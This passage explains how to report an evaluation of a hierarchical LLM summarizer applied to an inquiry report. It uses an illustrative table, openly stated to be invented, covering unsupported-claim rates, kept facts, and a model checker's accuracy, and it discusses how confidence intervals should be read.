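The evaluation of the inquiry summary could begin like this: "People checked a random sample of claims from each of the 18 intermediate outputs, and every claim in the final summary, against the inquiry report. A model from a different provider than the summarizer's also checked all the claims. Two people labeled the same 50 claims and agreed on 46 before discussing them. The error rates come from the human labels, without correction." These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

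| | Chunk summaries | Second-level summaries | Final summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Claims sampled for human checking | 150 of 900 | 60 of 180 | 40 of 40 |
| Unsupported claims in the sample | 6 (4.0%) | 3 (5.0%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| 95% interval for this run | 1.8 to 8.5% | 1.7 to 13.7% | Not needed |
| Required facts kept | 80 of 84 | 50 of 56 | 27 of 30 |
| Model checker's specificity | 90% | 81% | 87% |
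| Inserted errors it found | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Claims it flagged | 114 | 40 | 7 |
| Flags still unresolved | 54 | 1 | 1 |

The report should also explain the unresolved flags. Here, 54 of them are on claims in the chunk summaries that nobody has compared with the chunks. The other two concern the year construction began, which differs between chunks 13 and 14. The reader of the final summary needs to know about that conflict, the three missing facts, and the correction of "rejected" to "deferred".

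People found only 10 unsupported claims in the samples, too few to estimate the checker's sensitivity to natural errors at each stage, so the report gives the results for inserted errors and labels them as such. The intervals for the chunk and second-level summaries overlap widely, so the evaluation does not show that merging raised the error rate. The intervals apply only to this run. To estimate how the pipeline performs on other inquiry reports, the developer would have to evaluate several of them and calculate the intervals by resampling whole reports.
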